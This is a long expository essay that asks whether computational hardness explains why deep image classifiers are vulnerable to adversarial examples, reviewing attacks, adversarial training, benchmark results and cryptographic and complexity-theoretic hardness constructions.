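# Does computational hardness explain why deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples?

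## What needs explaining and five possible answers

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. The classifiers discussed here take an image and return one label from a fixed list. The most accurate are deep neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training algorithm tunes the weights on labelled images until the network's labels mostly match the given ones. These networks do very well on ordinary photographs, but an attacker can change the network's label for nearly any photograph by altering the image too faintly for a person to notice. Researchers have known this about deep networks since 2013 and still disagree about the reason.

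One proposed explanation, the hardness account, comes from theoretical computer science. According to this account, robust classifiers exist and the available images contain enough information to identify one, but no learning algorithm can find one in a feasible amount of time. The account has several rivals, which are easier to compare after seeing an example of an attack.

In the usual illustration, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy started with a photograph that GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google, labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They worked out whether raising or lowering each colour value would make the network's answer worse, then moved every value by 0.007 in the harmful direction. This amount corresponds to the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. GoogLeNet labelled the altered picture "gibbon"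 with 99.3% confidence, although to a person it still shows the same panda.

Simple addition explains part of this. Suppose some part of the network computes a weighted sum of n inputs, and the weights have average magnitude m. An attacker who shifts each input by ε, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative, moves the sum by εmn. This effect grows with n while the shift per input stays at ε, so thousands of invisible changes to an image add up to a large change in the sum. Goodfellow and colleagues took this nearly linear behaviour to be the primary cause of the vulnerability. Whether or not they were right, it explains why attacks take so little computation.

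### Budgets, accuracies and attacks

Researchers treat an image as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each colour value of each pixel, and the attacker's change as a second list z that they add to the first. A norm turns z into a single length. The perturbation budget ε is the greatest length the attacker may use. Two norms dominate the literature:

‖z‖∞ = maxᵢ |zᵢ|

‖z‖₂ = √(Σᵢ zᵢ²)

Under the first, written ℓ∞, the attacker may change every value, but none by more than ε. Under the second, written ℓ2, the limit applies only to the total change, which the attacker may concentrate in a few pixels or spread over all of them.

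Most of the evidence comes from two collections of images. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 small colour images, 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as aeroplane, cat and truck, with 10,000 of them reserved for testing. ImageNet, in its usual form, has about 1.3 million larger training photographs in 1,000 classes. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up a public leaderboard of robust networks with fixed budgets: 8/255 in ℓ∞ or 0.5 in ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in ℓ∞ on ImageNet. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, and changing all of them by 8/255 gives a change of ℓ2 length 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget. Researchers settled on these budgets on the testable assumption that no change within them alters what people see in the picture.

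Now let X be a random image, f(X) its correct label and h the classifier. The ordinary error and the robust error are

P( h(X) ≠ f(X) )

P( there is a z with ‖z‖ ≤ ε such that h(X + z) ≠ f(X + z) )

An image counts as a failure if at least one change within the budget causes an error, even if a random change of the same size would almost never do so. Because z = 0 is an allowed change, the robust error can never be smaller than the ordinary error.

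Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy should be the share that it classifies correctly under every allowed change, but nobody can compute that for a large network. Croce and colleagues point out that the exact calculation is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, meaning that a fast general method for it would also solve a huge class of problems for which nobody has one. (The hardness account concerns the different problem of finding a robust network, rather than checking an existing one.) Researchers therefore attack the network as strongly as they can and measure the share of images that it still classifies correctly. The errors they find are real, but they can miss others, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true figure, and a weak attack can leave it much too high.

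The standard test is white-box, meaning that the attacker knows everything about the network, including its weights. The basic white-box method is projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker calculates how the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse, depends on each colour value, takes a step that raises it, pulls the result back inside the budget, and repeats. PGD can fail when the attacker chooses a poor step size or loss, and many defences once looked strong only because of such failures. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built AutoAttack to remove those choices. It runs four attacks in turn, each on the images that the earlier ones failed to get misclassified: two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different losses, a third white-box attack that searches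 for the smallest change that flips the label, and a black-box attack that uses only the network's outputs. They tested it on more than 50 networks from 35 papers. In all but two cases it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 networks it cut the figure by more than 10%.

The main defence that has held up is adversarial training, in which the network trains on examples that the training program attacks afresh at each step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a minimisation wrapped around a maximisation:

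min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximisation finds, for an image x with label y, the change δ within the budget that makes the loss L largest. The outer minimisation chooses the weights θ that make the average of these worst losses over the images smallest. In practice, the program attacks a small batch of images with PGD against the current weights, adjusts the weights so that the network does better on the attacked images, and repeats this with the next batch. Mądry and colleagues tested the inner step by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images, and found that for each image the loss ended at nearly the same value every time. They concluded that the maximisation is tractable in practice. A hard learning problem would lie in the outer minimisation, which nobody can check in the same way because nobody knows how low the average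 could go.

The fact that needs explaining is how much accuracy networks lose under attack. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255 in ℓ∞, the RobustBench leaderboard shows an ordinary network falling from about 95% accuracy to 0% under AutoAttack, while the best robust network keeps about 74%. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports accuracy about one percentage point higher for a network that is not on the leaderboard.

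### Two questions, not one

People often conflate two questions. One is why ordinary training produces networks that an attacker can defeat every time. The other is why training for robustness still falls short.

Much of the answer to the first question needs no complexity theory. Goodfellow and colleagues observed that, by the universal approximation theorem, a network with enough units can represent practically any function, including robust ones. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find such a function, and the loss in ordinary training contains no term for altered images. An ordinary network could therefore be fragile even if a robust one were easy to find. This doesn't explain why accuracy on altered images falls as low as 0%, when one might have expected ordinary training to produce partial robustness. Explanations based on linearity, the architecture, or the fragile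 features that ordinary training picks up are mostly attempts to account for this.

Computational hardness cannot explain why an ordinary network's robust accuracy falls to 0%, because a feasible algorithm does better. Adversarial training, which people already use, raises robust accuracy to 74%.

The second question does leave something for the account to explain. The best network on the leaderboard has a clean accuracy of about 94%, so the attack still lowers its accuracy by about 20 points. Robust networks also tend to have lower clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 96 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks with ordinary networks of the same or a closely related design and found that the adversarially trained networks' clean accuracy was 7.6 points lower on average.

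### The five answers

*Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) listed four mutually exclusive reasons why all known classification algorithms might be vulnerable. Later that year, *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) added a missing case, in which a robust classifier exists but could take impossibly long to run. *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan, 2019) described all five cases as possible "worlds". Four questions, asked in order, distinguish them. Does a robust classifier exist? Can a computer run it in reasonable time? Is a reasonable number of training images enough to identify it? Can an algorithm find it from those images in reasonable time? The first no determines the case, and the fifth case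 is a yes to all four.

1. None exists: every classifier, however slow or elaborate, makes too many mistakes within the budget.
2. Infeasible to run: a robust classifier exists as a mathematical function, but no computer can evaluate it in reasonable time.
3. Too little data: a usable robust classifier exists, but singling it out takes far more images than anyone has.
4. The hardness account: a usable robust classifier exists and the data suffice, but no feasible learning algorithm finds it.
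5. Not found yet: all four questions have the answer yes, and researchers have still to hit on the right algorithm.

For each of the first four explanations, theorists have constructed an artificial classification task in which it is the correct one, though some of these results rely on an unproved but standard assumption from cryptography. The artificial tasks cannot show which explanation holds for photographs. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) still lists data, computation and geometry as the reasons that theorists have explored.

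The answers exclude each other only for a fixed perturbation budget and target accuracy. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn any image into the same uniform grey, so no robust classifier exists. At 8/255, whether one exists is an open question. The right answer can also depend on the target accuracy. A better algorithm could be enough to reach 80%, while 90% might require more images than exist and 99% might be impossible for any classifier. Different answers may therefore explain different parts of the missing 20 points.

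All five answers also assume an attacker with unlimited computing power, because the robust error counts any harmful change that exists, however hard it is to find. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (2025) reviews results in both directions on whether limiting the attacker's computing power helps. Garg and others used digital signatures to build classifiers that resist every attacker with limited computing power, although no classifier resists an unlimited one. But Mahloujifar and Mahmoody found settings in which a fast attacker does as well as an unlimited one. Such limits hardly matter for present image networks, because the attacker needs little computing power; the panda example took a single step of calculation.

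### What "computationally hard" means, and why one dataset fits it badly

Complexity theorists study how the resources needed to solve a problem grow with its size n, rather than just how long it takes, as Aaronson (2011) explains in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*. The school method multiplies two n-digit numbers in about n² steps. The fastest method that Aaronson cites for factoring an n-digit number into primes takes about 2 to the power of the cube root of n. The difference is slight for small numbers but grows without limit. A problem is computationally hard if every algorithm for it has a running time that grows faster than any polynomial in n, that is, faster than n², n³ or n to any other fixed power.

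Aaronson grants that this definition counts an algorithm that takes 1.00000001ⁿ steps as inefficient and one that takes n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps as efficient, though in practice the first would be much faster. Theorists accept the definition because such cases rarely come up.

Defining hardness for learning also requires a family of possible data sources, which Bubeck and colleagues call a classification task. The learner receives examples from one source, without knowing which, and has to produce a classifier that is robust on that source. Robust learning is hard if no algorithm can do this for every source in the family in time polynomial in the number of values per input.

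CIFAR-10 is not a family in either sense, because its images always have 3,072 values and come from one source. There is a possible program that stores the weights of the best possible robust network and prints them without reading any data. Nobody knows how to write that program, but it exists, so robust learning on CIFAR-10 is technically easy under the definition. To apply the definition meaningfully, one has to place the dataset in a growing family, such as one with ever higher image resolution, ever more classes or an ever lower permitted error rate. Nothing about CIFAR-10 favours one of these families over the others, and learning could be hard in one and easy in another.

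Cryptographers have the same difficulty with fixed-length keys, and they deal with it by estimating how many operations it would take to break a key of a particular size. The counterpart here would be an estimate of how many operations the best learning algorithm needs to reach, say, 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Asking for that estimate is sensible, but it is an empirical question that can't be settled by a theorem about growth rates. Degwekar and colleagues also caution that the five worlds use polynomial time as a coarse stand-in for "feasible" and a large constant accuracy as a stand-in for "successful". They do not attempt finer trade-offs between running time and accuracy, which include the difference between 74% and 94%.

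### What one would expect to see

If no robust classifier exists at the usual perturbation budget, people should be fooled too, because a human observer is also a classifier. Images from different classes should often lie within twice the budget of each other, so that an attacker could turn a cat image and a dog image into the same picture halfway between them. Researchers can measure these distances, at least among the images in a dataset. Robust accuracy should also have a limit that no method, amount of data or amount of computing can raise. Bubeck and colleagues counted human vision as evidence against this answer.

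If the infeasible-to-run answer is right, recognizing images under attack should be slow for any device. Networks that spend more computation on each image should keep getting more robust, and no compact network should ever match them. People can name an object at a glance, which would count against this answer if human vision is robust in the relevant sense.

A network trained on too little data should do well under attack on its training images and badly on new ones. This difference, called the robust generalisation gap, does appear in adversarial training, and *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (2026) describes the overfitting as severe. More images should then narrow the gap. Theory puts some limit on how much a shortage of data can explain. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026) proves that in the worst case robust learning needs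 no more examples than ordinary learning, up to a constant factor. But the proof compares worst cases over all possible sources of data, so for a particular source, such as photographs, robustness may still require many more examples than plain accuracy.

The gap alone does not show whether the cause is too little data or computational hardness, because a large network facing a hard learning task could still memorise its training images, including the attacked versions, and then fail on new ones. The two explanations differ in how much more data would help. If data were the bottleneck, a moderate increase would help, and further increases would keep helping until the gap closed. If computation were the bottleneck, the existing images would already contain enough information to learn the task, and adding more would do little for any feasible algorithm. We would also expect each extra point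 of robust accuracy to need steeply more computation, and unrelated training methods to slow down at about the same level. The artificial tasks behind the hardness account are much harder than this, since no feasible learner does noticeably better than guessing on them once an attacker is at work. On CIFAR-10, guessing gives 10% and adversarial training gives 74%, so photographs are not that hard at this budget, and the account needs a milder form if it is to apply to them at all.

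If the right algorithm exists but has not been found yet, new ideas should occasionally raise robust accuracy without more data or computing, and someone should eventually succeed. Only success would prove this answer, and failure is weak evidence against it because the hardness account also predicts a long run of disappointing defences. Telling the two apart requires other evidence, such as a reason to think that photographs resemble the artificial hard tasks, or a system that learns robust vision with limited resources. Degwekar and colleagues, who built some of those hard tasks, lean towards an undiscovered algorithm. They proved that any such task would yield a one-way function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to invert and is the minimal ingredient of cryptography. They would find it very surprising if image classification yielded one.

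## Proofs that robust classifiers can exist yet be infeasible to learn

The artificial tasks behind the hardness account all rely on a secret. In most of them, each example carries two signs of its class: an obvious one that a tiny change to the input erases, and one that survives any small change but can only be read with a key that no fast algorithm can work out from examples. An ordinary learner finds the obvious sign and reaches perfect accuracy on unaltered inputs. Once an attacker erases that sign, the learner can only guess, although a classifier with the key would still answer correctly.

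The inputs in most of these tasks are bit strings rather than images, so the perturbation budget is the number of bits the attacker may flip.

### A worked example: the tagged generator

A pseudorandom generator is a fast procedure G that stretches a short random string, called the seed, into a longer one that no polynomial-time algorithm can tell from truly random bits. More exactly, any such algorithm's advantage over guessing shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in the length of the seed. In a short note of November 2018, Bubeck and colleagues turned such a generator into a classification task. Degwekar and colleagues give it in this form:

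class 0: the bit 0, followed by G(s), where s is a random seed of n bits and G(s) has 2n bits

class 1: the bit 1, followed by 2n random bits

The first bit encodes the class, so a learner that uses it is 100% accurate on clean examples. The attacker sets this bit to 0 on every example, which takes at most one bit flip per example.

Suppose some fast learner still produced a classifier with robust accuracy clearly above 50%. Anyone could then build a fast test to tell G's output from random bits. They would generate training examples, which takes only G and a supply of random bits, and run the learner on them. To test a string of unknown origin, they would put a 0 in front of it and run the classifier on the result. Attacked examples of both classes have exactly this form, so the classifier would be right clearly more than half the time. The definition of a pseudorandom generator rules out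 such a test.

A robust classifier exists all the same, as a counting argument shows. Let the classifier ignore the tag and answer "class 0" if the remaining 2n bits lie within r flips of any possible output of G, and "class 1" otherwise. It is always right about class 0, since r flips cannot carry an output more than r flips away from where it started. It can go wrong on class 1 only if the random string happened to lie within 2r flips of some output to begin with. The number of strings within R flips of a given string, for R up to n, is

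Σ_{i ≤ R} C(2n, i) ≤ 2^(2n·H(R/2n)), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p).

There are at most 2ⁿ outputs and 2²ⁿ strings in all, so the share of strings within R flips of any output is at most

2ⁿ · 2^(2n·H(R/2n)) / 2²ⁿ = 2^(−n(1 − 2H(R/2n))).

This share approaches zero as n grows if H(R/2n) is below one half, which requires R to be below about 11% of the 2n bits. Since R = 2r, the classifier tolerates flips in up to about 5.5% of the bits. With n = 1,000 and 100 flips allowed, fewer than one random string in 10¹⁸ causes an error.

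### What the trapdoor adds

This classifier has to compare its input with all 2ⁿ outputs, which is infeasible in practice. No fast classifier could work without the tag, because it would again distinguish G's output from random bits. With an ordinary generator, then, the task illustrates that a robust classifier can exist but be infeasible to run, rather than illustrating the hardness account.

To get a robust classifier that runs fast, Bubeck and colleagues used the Blum–Blum–Shub generator, which has a trapdoor, a secret key that makes its output easy to recognise. The key is the pair of large primes, p and q, whose product is the number N used by the generator. In the version that Degwekar and colleagues describe, the generator starts from a random number and squares it repeatedly, keeping only the remainder on division by N each time. It outputs one bit of each result, then the last result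 in full. Someone who knows p and q can take square roots modulo N, run the chain backwards from that last number and check every bit. There is only one way back because both primes leave remainder 3 on division by 4, which guarantees that each square has exactly one root that is also a square. To anyone without the primes, the output looks random if the quadratic residuosity assumption is true, which is that no fast algorithm can tell squares from non-squares modulo N without the factors of N.

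Each pair of primes gives a different source of data, and a hardness claim needs such a family of sources. Every source has a fast classifier with p and q written into its code. A learner with unlimited time could identify this classifier from roughly as many examples as the key has bits, because each example rules out a sizable fraction of the wrong keys. But no fast learner beats chance on all the sources.

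The note had a gap, however. The backward check works on an undamaged string. If the attacker may flip c bits, the classifier has to try every way of undoing c flips. There are about nᶜ of these, which is polynomial in n only if c stays fixed as n grows. Degwekar and colleagues pointed this out and added that nobody knows whether the factors still help when an attacker merely deletes the last number. They also closed the gap by passing the generator's output through an error-correcting code, as Bubeck and colleagues acknowledged in their 2019 paper. The code adds redundancy, so a fast decoder can recover the original string even if a fixed fraction of the bits is wrong.

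### Learners that see only averages

The generator result depends on an unproved assumption about factoring-like problems. Six months before it, Bubeck and colleagues had proved a hardness result that needs no such assumption, at the price of restricting what the learner may do. They used the statistical-query model, which the computer scientist Michael Kearns introduced in the 1990s. In this model the learner never sees an example. It submits a function ψ that assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each labelled input, and it receives

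E[ψ(X, f(X))] + ξ, with |ξ| ≤ τ,

that is, the average of ψ over the data, with an error of at most τ. A learner that sees real examples can imitate T such queries with roughly T/τ² of them.

Gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks, roughly fits this description. At each step it computes how the loss on a batch of images changes with each weight. Each result is an average over the batch of a quantity that depends on a single labelled image, which is the kind of average a statistical query returns. Sampling error in the batch corresponds to ξ. Adversarial training also fits, because the attacked version of an image depends only on that image, its label and the current weights. The match is loose because sampling error is random, whereas ξ may be the worst error within τ, and because a very small batch reveals something about individual images.

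The task starts from two distributions on the number line, each made of narrow peaks at the zeros of a Hermite polynomial. The two polynomials are consecutive in the Hermite family, so the peaks of the two distributions interleave, at distances of order 1/√m or more. With suitable weights on the peaks, both distributions match a Gaussian in their first m moments, meaning the averages of x, x² and so on up to xᵐ.

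Bubeck and colleagues choose k secret directions in d-dimensional space, all at right angles to each other. Along each secret direction, they draw an example's position from one comb for class 0 and from the other for class 1. In all other directions, the example is Gaussian noise. Anyone who knows the secret directions can classify robustly by checking which comb fits most of the k positions. The classes lie a distance of order √(k/m) apart, so using more secret directions makes the classifier more robust.

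The two classes look the same to a learner that doesn't know the directions. The combs match the Gaussian in their low moments, and a query that detects the remaining differences does so for only a tiny share of the possible sets of directions. There are exponentially many sets that are nearly at right angles to one another, so the learner needs exponentially many queries to find the right one, even if each answer is exponentially precise. Finally, the construction again adds a tag, a coordinate equal to 0 for one class and to a small number ρ for the other. A simple linear classifier learns the tag quickly, but an attacker with a budget of ρ can erase it.

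In the 2019 version, Bubeck and colleagues state that the robust classifier tolerates changes of ℓ2 length log^0.49 d, while the examples have length of order √d. For d = 3,072, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, these expressions are about 2.8 and 55, ignoring constant factors that the theorem leaves unspecified. The robust classifier in the generator task tolerates larger changes, comparable in size to the examples. They also extend the result to ℓ∞ with a transformation that mixes all the coordinates and spreads the tag across them. The attacker can then erase the tag by changing each coordinate slightly, much as in the panda example.

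Some learning methods fall outside the model, such as nearest-neighbour classification, which gives a new input the label of the most similar training example. Bubeck and colleagues could not prove that their task is also hard for these methods, but they believed it was. They noted that the only known problems that need exponentially many queries but have fast algorithms involve systems of linear equations over finite fields. Cryptographers have since found better evidence. *Continuous LWE* (2020) studies a close variant with evenly spaced teeth, and proves that a fast algorithm for it would give a fast quantum algorithm for the hardest cases of certain problems about lattices. Lattices are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and much of modern cryptography assumes that these problems are hard. *Cryptographic Hardness of Score Estimation* (2024) cites a later hardness proof by Gupte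 and others based on learning with errors, the problem behind many lattice-based encryption schemes.

### Weaker assumptions and a task without a tag

Degwekar and colleagues showed that if one-way functions exist, then there are classification tasks for which a robust classifier exists but is infeasible to learn. A one-way function f is easy to compute, but given f(x) for a random x, any fast algorithm has at most a negligible chance of finding an input that f maps to f(x). Nobody has proved that such functions exist, but multiplying two large primes is the standard candidate.

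From any one-way function cryptographers can build a pseudorandom function F, which takes a secret key k and returns one bit for each input. Without the key, no fast algorithm can tell its answers from coin tosses. The task uses an error-correcting code, Encode:

class 0: the bit 0, followed by Encode(x, F_k(x))

class 1: the bit 1, followed by Encode(x, 1 − F_k(x))

A classifier that knows k decodes the string, computes F_k(x) and compares. It tolerates flips in up to m/8 of the m bits in the encoded part. Once the attacker has erased the tag, a learner without k has to predict F_k at a new input, and it can do no better than a coin toss.

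As the authors remark, even unaltered examples would be infeasible to classify without the tag, so the perturbation is not what makes this task hard. The same is true of the generator and the combs. Each of the three is an already unlearnable problem with an added tag that gives the answer and that an attacker can remove. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) made this step general by proving that if any class of functions is hard to learn in the ordinary sense, some class is hard to learn robustly. The analogy with photographs is therefore weak, since ordinary image classification works well without such a tag.

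Another task from Degwekar and colleagues, which has no tag, avoids this objection. It uses a linear code, which is a set of bit strings defined by parity checks. Each check requires some group of bits to contain an even number of ones. Class 0 consists of 8n-bit strings from the code, and class 1 consists of the same strings with every bit flipped. Given enough clean examples, a learner can recover the code by solving linear equations, and can then classify perfectly and even produce new examples of both classes. But each check it recovers typically involves about half the bits, so a modest number of random flips makes the results useless.

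The robust classifier uses a hidden set of n parity checks that each involve only about √n/3 bits. Every check covers an odd number of bits, so a string from class 0 passes all of them and a string from class 1 fails all of them. Each bit belongs to few checks, so an attacker who flips √n bits can change the results of at most a third of the checks, and a majority vote still gives the right class. Finding these small checks is infeasible if learning parity with noise is hard, meaning that no fast algorithm can tell slightly corrupted strings of a random linear code from random strings. The best algorithm that Degwekar and colleagues cite for a polynomial number of samples takes roughly 2^(n/log log n) time. This design is more natural but less robust, tolerating √n flips when a classifier with unlimited time could tolerate flips in about a tenth of the bits.

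In this task the attack itself creates the difficulty, because the rule that works on clean examples becomes useless on slightly damaged ones. However, random flips are enough to defeat every fast learner here, whereas image networks usually withstand random noise as large as the changes a deliberate attack makes.

The same paper describes tasks in which robust classifiers exist but none runs efficiently. One of them replaces F_k in the encoded task with a function g that, on a typical input, no fast algorithm can compute better than by guessing. With the tag erased, every fast classifier fails, no matter what information it was given in advance, while a slow one can decode the string and compute g. This construction needs no cryptographic assumption, because a simple counting argument shows that a function chosen completely at random is hard enough.

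### Simple classes of classifier

*The Complexity of Adversarially Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with Agnostic Noise* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi, 2020) calls the earlier cryptographic tasks artificial because they do not correspond to any natural class of functions. Theorists have also asked whether requiring robustness makes simple, standard classes hard to learn. The simplest is the halfspace, which classifies an input by whether a weighted sum of its features exceeds a threshold.

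*On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization* (Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan, 2019) proves for ℓ∞ changes that if some halfspace classifies every example correctly under every allowed change, a fast algorithm can find one that is just as robust. The worst change to a weighted sum is easy to compute, as in the panda example, so the learner can look for examples that its current weights misclassify under that change and correct the weights until none remain.

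Robust learning becomes harder for degree-2 polynomial threshold functions, which also use products of pairs of inputs. Finding the worst change to an input then requires maximising a quadratic polynomial over a cube, which is NP-hard. Awasthi and colleagues show that a fast learner can still succeed if it settles for a budget smaller by a factor of order √(log n), where n is the number of coordinates. They also show that, under standard assumptions, some loss of this kind is unavoidable. Fast algorithms can learn this class when there is no attacker, so requiring robustness makes learning computationally harder for a natural class. However, the loss is a slowly growing factor in the budget, which is far milder than being reduced to guessing.

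This lower bound applies only to proper learners, which must output a classifier from the class under study, here another degree-2 threshold function. Improper learners may output any classifier, and deep learning is improper in this sense because the trained network need not have the same form as the unknown true rule. The bound therefore doesn't rule out that a robust classifier that is larger or has a different form could be easy to find.

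When labels are noisy and no halfspace fits them all, the learner has to come close to the best one. Diakonikolas and colleagues let the learner withstand slightly less than the full budget γ and make slightly more errors than the best halfspace. For inputs scaled to length at most 1, their proper learner takes time 2^O(1/γ²) times a polynomial in the dimension d against ℓ2 attacks, and d^O(1/γ²) against ℓ∞ attacks. They also prove that no proper learner can do much better against ℓ∞, assuming that even approximately solving a standard logic problem takes exponential time. So ℓ∞, the norm used for the usual 8/255 budget, is the harder case for proper learners. They left open whether improper learners could be much faster.

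*Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals* (2025) gives a partly positive answer for data from log-concave distributions, a broad family that includes Gaussians. Its improper learner comes within ε of the best error in time d^Õ(1/ε²), where the tilde hides logarithmic factors. The best known algorithm for learning noisy halfspaces without robustness takes about as long, so requiring robustness adds little to the running time. The time is still enormous for small ε because the labels are noisy. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (2026) describes strong computational barriers for noisy halfspaces even when the data is Gaussian and the test inputs are unaltered.

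The 2025 method is difficult to extend to richer classes. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (2026) points out that it can fail even for two halfspaces together, because they can enclose a band much thinner than the perturbation budget. The paper instead studies classifiers with few inputs near their decision boundaries, and notes that learning this whole class without assumptions about the data can take exponentially many examples.

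A shortage of data also explains some results that look like computational hardness. A monotone conjunction is a rule that labels a string "yes" only if every bit in some fixed group is 1. Gourdeau and colleagues proved that, on uniformly random strings of n bits, a learner with polynomially many examples can withstand an attacker who flips on the order of log n bits, but no more. This limit holds even if the learner has unlimited computing power. If the group has 2r bits and r grows faster than log n, a random string almost never satisfies the rule, so the training examples will almost certainly all be labeled "no" and give no hint about which bits matter. But about half of the 2r bits are already 1 in a typical string, so an attacker with r flips can often set the rest to 1 and change the true label to "yes".

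### Learning, attacking and verifying are different problems

Computational hardness also arises in verifying a trained network, which means proving that no allowed change to its input makes it err. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, reviews and extends the theory for networks of ReLU units, which keep positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Checking that the outputs stay within given bounds for all allowed inputs is co-NP-complete, so a fast general method is as unlikely as one for an NP-hard problem. Detecting a backdoor, a hidden trigger planted in the network, is even harder if the standard conjectures of complexity theory are right.

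Proofs that verifying a network is hard rely on specially built networks. One of Wurm's proofs turns a logical formula with m clauses into a network whose output is the number of clauses the input satisfies. The output can reach m exactly when the formula has a solution, so checking whether it can is as hard as deciding whether the formula has one. This makes verification hard in the worst case, but a network trained on photographs need not contain such a formula, and a learner could aim for networks that are easy to verify.

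Hardness of verification also does not imply hardness of learning. Awasthi and colleagues point out that if all the data sat at a single point, a classifier that always gave that point's label would be perfectly robust, however hard it was to verify other classifiers there. To prove that learning is hard, they had to construct a set of about n² points that forces every robust classifier to be close to one particular polynomial.

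In the tagged tasks, only learning the robust classifier is infeasible. The attack takes a single flip, and anyone with the key and an error-correcting code can prove that the robust classifier withstands many flips. For degree-2 threshold functions, by contrast, learning is hard because finding the worst change is hard. This does not seem to be the obstacle for image networks, where Mądry and colleagues found the inner maximisation (the search for the worst change) tractable in practice.

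## Whether image classification could be one of these hard tasks

Theorists designed the tasks in the previous section to be hard, which nobody did with photographs, so the existence of these tasks doesn't show that image classification is one of them. Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from very similar theorems. Bubeck and colleagues took theirs to suggest that adversarial examples may be an unavoidable by-product of the computational limits of learning algorithms. Degwekar and colleagues strengthened the constructions but disagreed with that conclusion, because of a further theorem showing that hard tasks of this kind can be used to build cryptography.

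### From a hard task to a one-way function

Degwekar and colleagues call this theorem a win-win result. If a task has an efficient robust classifier, either a fast algorithm can learn one or cryptographers can use the task to build something useful.

The exact version concerns two classes and makes two assumptions. The first is that some classifier gives the right answer under every allowed change for at least 90% of the examples in each class. The second is that a single efficient attacker can alter examples so that no efficiently learned classifier labels more than 60% of them correctly. If both hold, one-way functions exist.

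The proof compares the attacked examples of class 0 with the attacked examples of class 1. The robust classifier labels at least 90% of the class 1 group as class 1, but at most 10% of the class 0 group, so the two groups differ by a gap of at least 0.8. An efficient algorithm can be right at most 60% of the time, which limits its gap to 0.2. A standard result in cryptography shows that a one-way function can be built from any two groups that differ this much but are nearly indistinguishable to efficient algorithms, provided that an efficient program can generate both.

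Roughly, the function takes a long string of random bits and uses them to choose a task from the family, generate labelled training examples and attack one more example. It outputs the training examples and the attacked example without its label. The function is easy to compute. Anyone who could work backwards from its output to the random bits could recover the missing label, and so would have the fast robust learner that the second assumption rules out.

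The figures of 90% and 60% are not essential. Degwekar and colleagues note that the argument works whenever the square of the larger gap exceeds the smaller one. If the robust classifier is right on a share a of attacked examples and efficient learners on at most a share c, the condition is

(2a − 1)² > 2c − 1.

With a = 0.95 and c = 0.90, the left side is 0.81 and the right side is 0.80, so even this modest shortfall would yield a one-way function.

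Under further conditions, the task also gives a weak form of public-key encryption. To send a secret bit, the sender takes a fresh example of class 0 or class 1 and runs the attacker on it. The receiver reads the bit with the robust classifier, which no eavesdropper can learn. The sender needs fresh examples, and the receiver needs a way to create a task together with its robust classifier. Degwekar and colleagues warn that this may be impossible for tasks "supplied by nature". With photographs, the message would be an attacked picture of a cat or a dog, and anyone who could still recognize the animal could read the bit.

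### How far the theorem reaches

Degwekar and colleagues would be surprised to find cryptography in images, so they lean towards what they call an optimistic interpretation, that a fast algorithm can probably find a robust classifier for any natural task that has one.

Most cryptographers already believe that one-way functions exist, but it would be surprising to get one from photographs. No theorem supports that judgement. One reason for it is that the known constructions hide a key on purpose, whereas the visible world was not designed to hide one. On the other hand, some learning problems seem to be hard although nobody designed them to keep secrets. Bubeck and colleagues list several that theorists have proved hard in the statistical-query model, including learning the functions that small neural networks compute. But neural networks still learn to label unaltered photographs very well,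 so such results show little about how hard it is to learn from a particular source of data.

The theorem also assumes a universal attacker, which no one has established for photographs. Such an attacker is one fixed procedure that defeats every efficient learner without looking at the classifier. PGD is efficient but not universal, because it calculates each change from the weights of the network under attack. Degwekar and colleagues say they do not know whether hardness against efficient attackers that depend on the classifier gives any cryptography. They can show that for every time limit T, a single attacker defeats all classifiers running within T, but this attacker needs time polynomial in T. A function built from it could take longer to compute than the adversaries it withstands are allowed to run, which makes it useless as a one-way function.

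Attacks on one image network carry over to others to some extent. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* that image changes computed to fool one robust classifier can also fool others with different architectures. But an attack that fools some other classifiers is still far from one that defeats every efficient learner. Robust image classification could therefore be infeasible to learn, with a different attack for each network, without giving cryptographers anything they know how to use.

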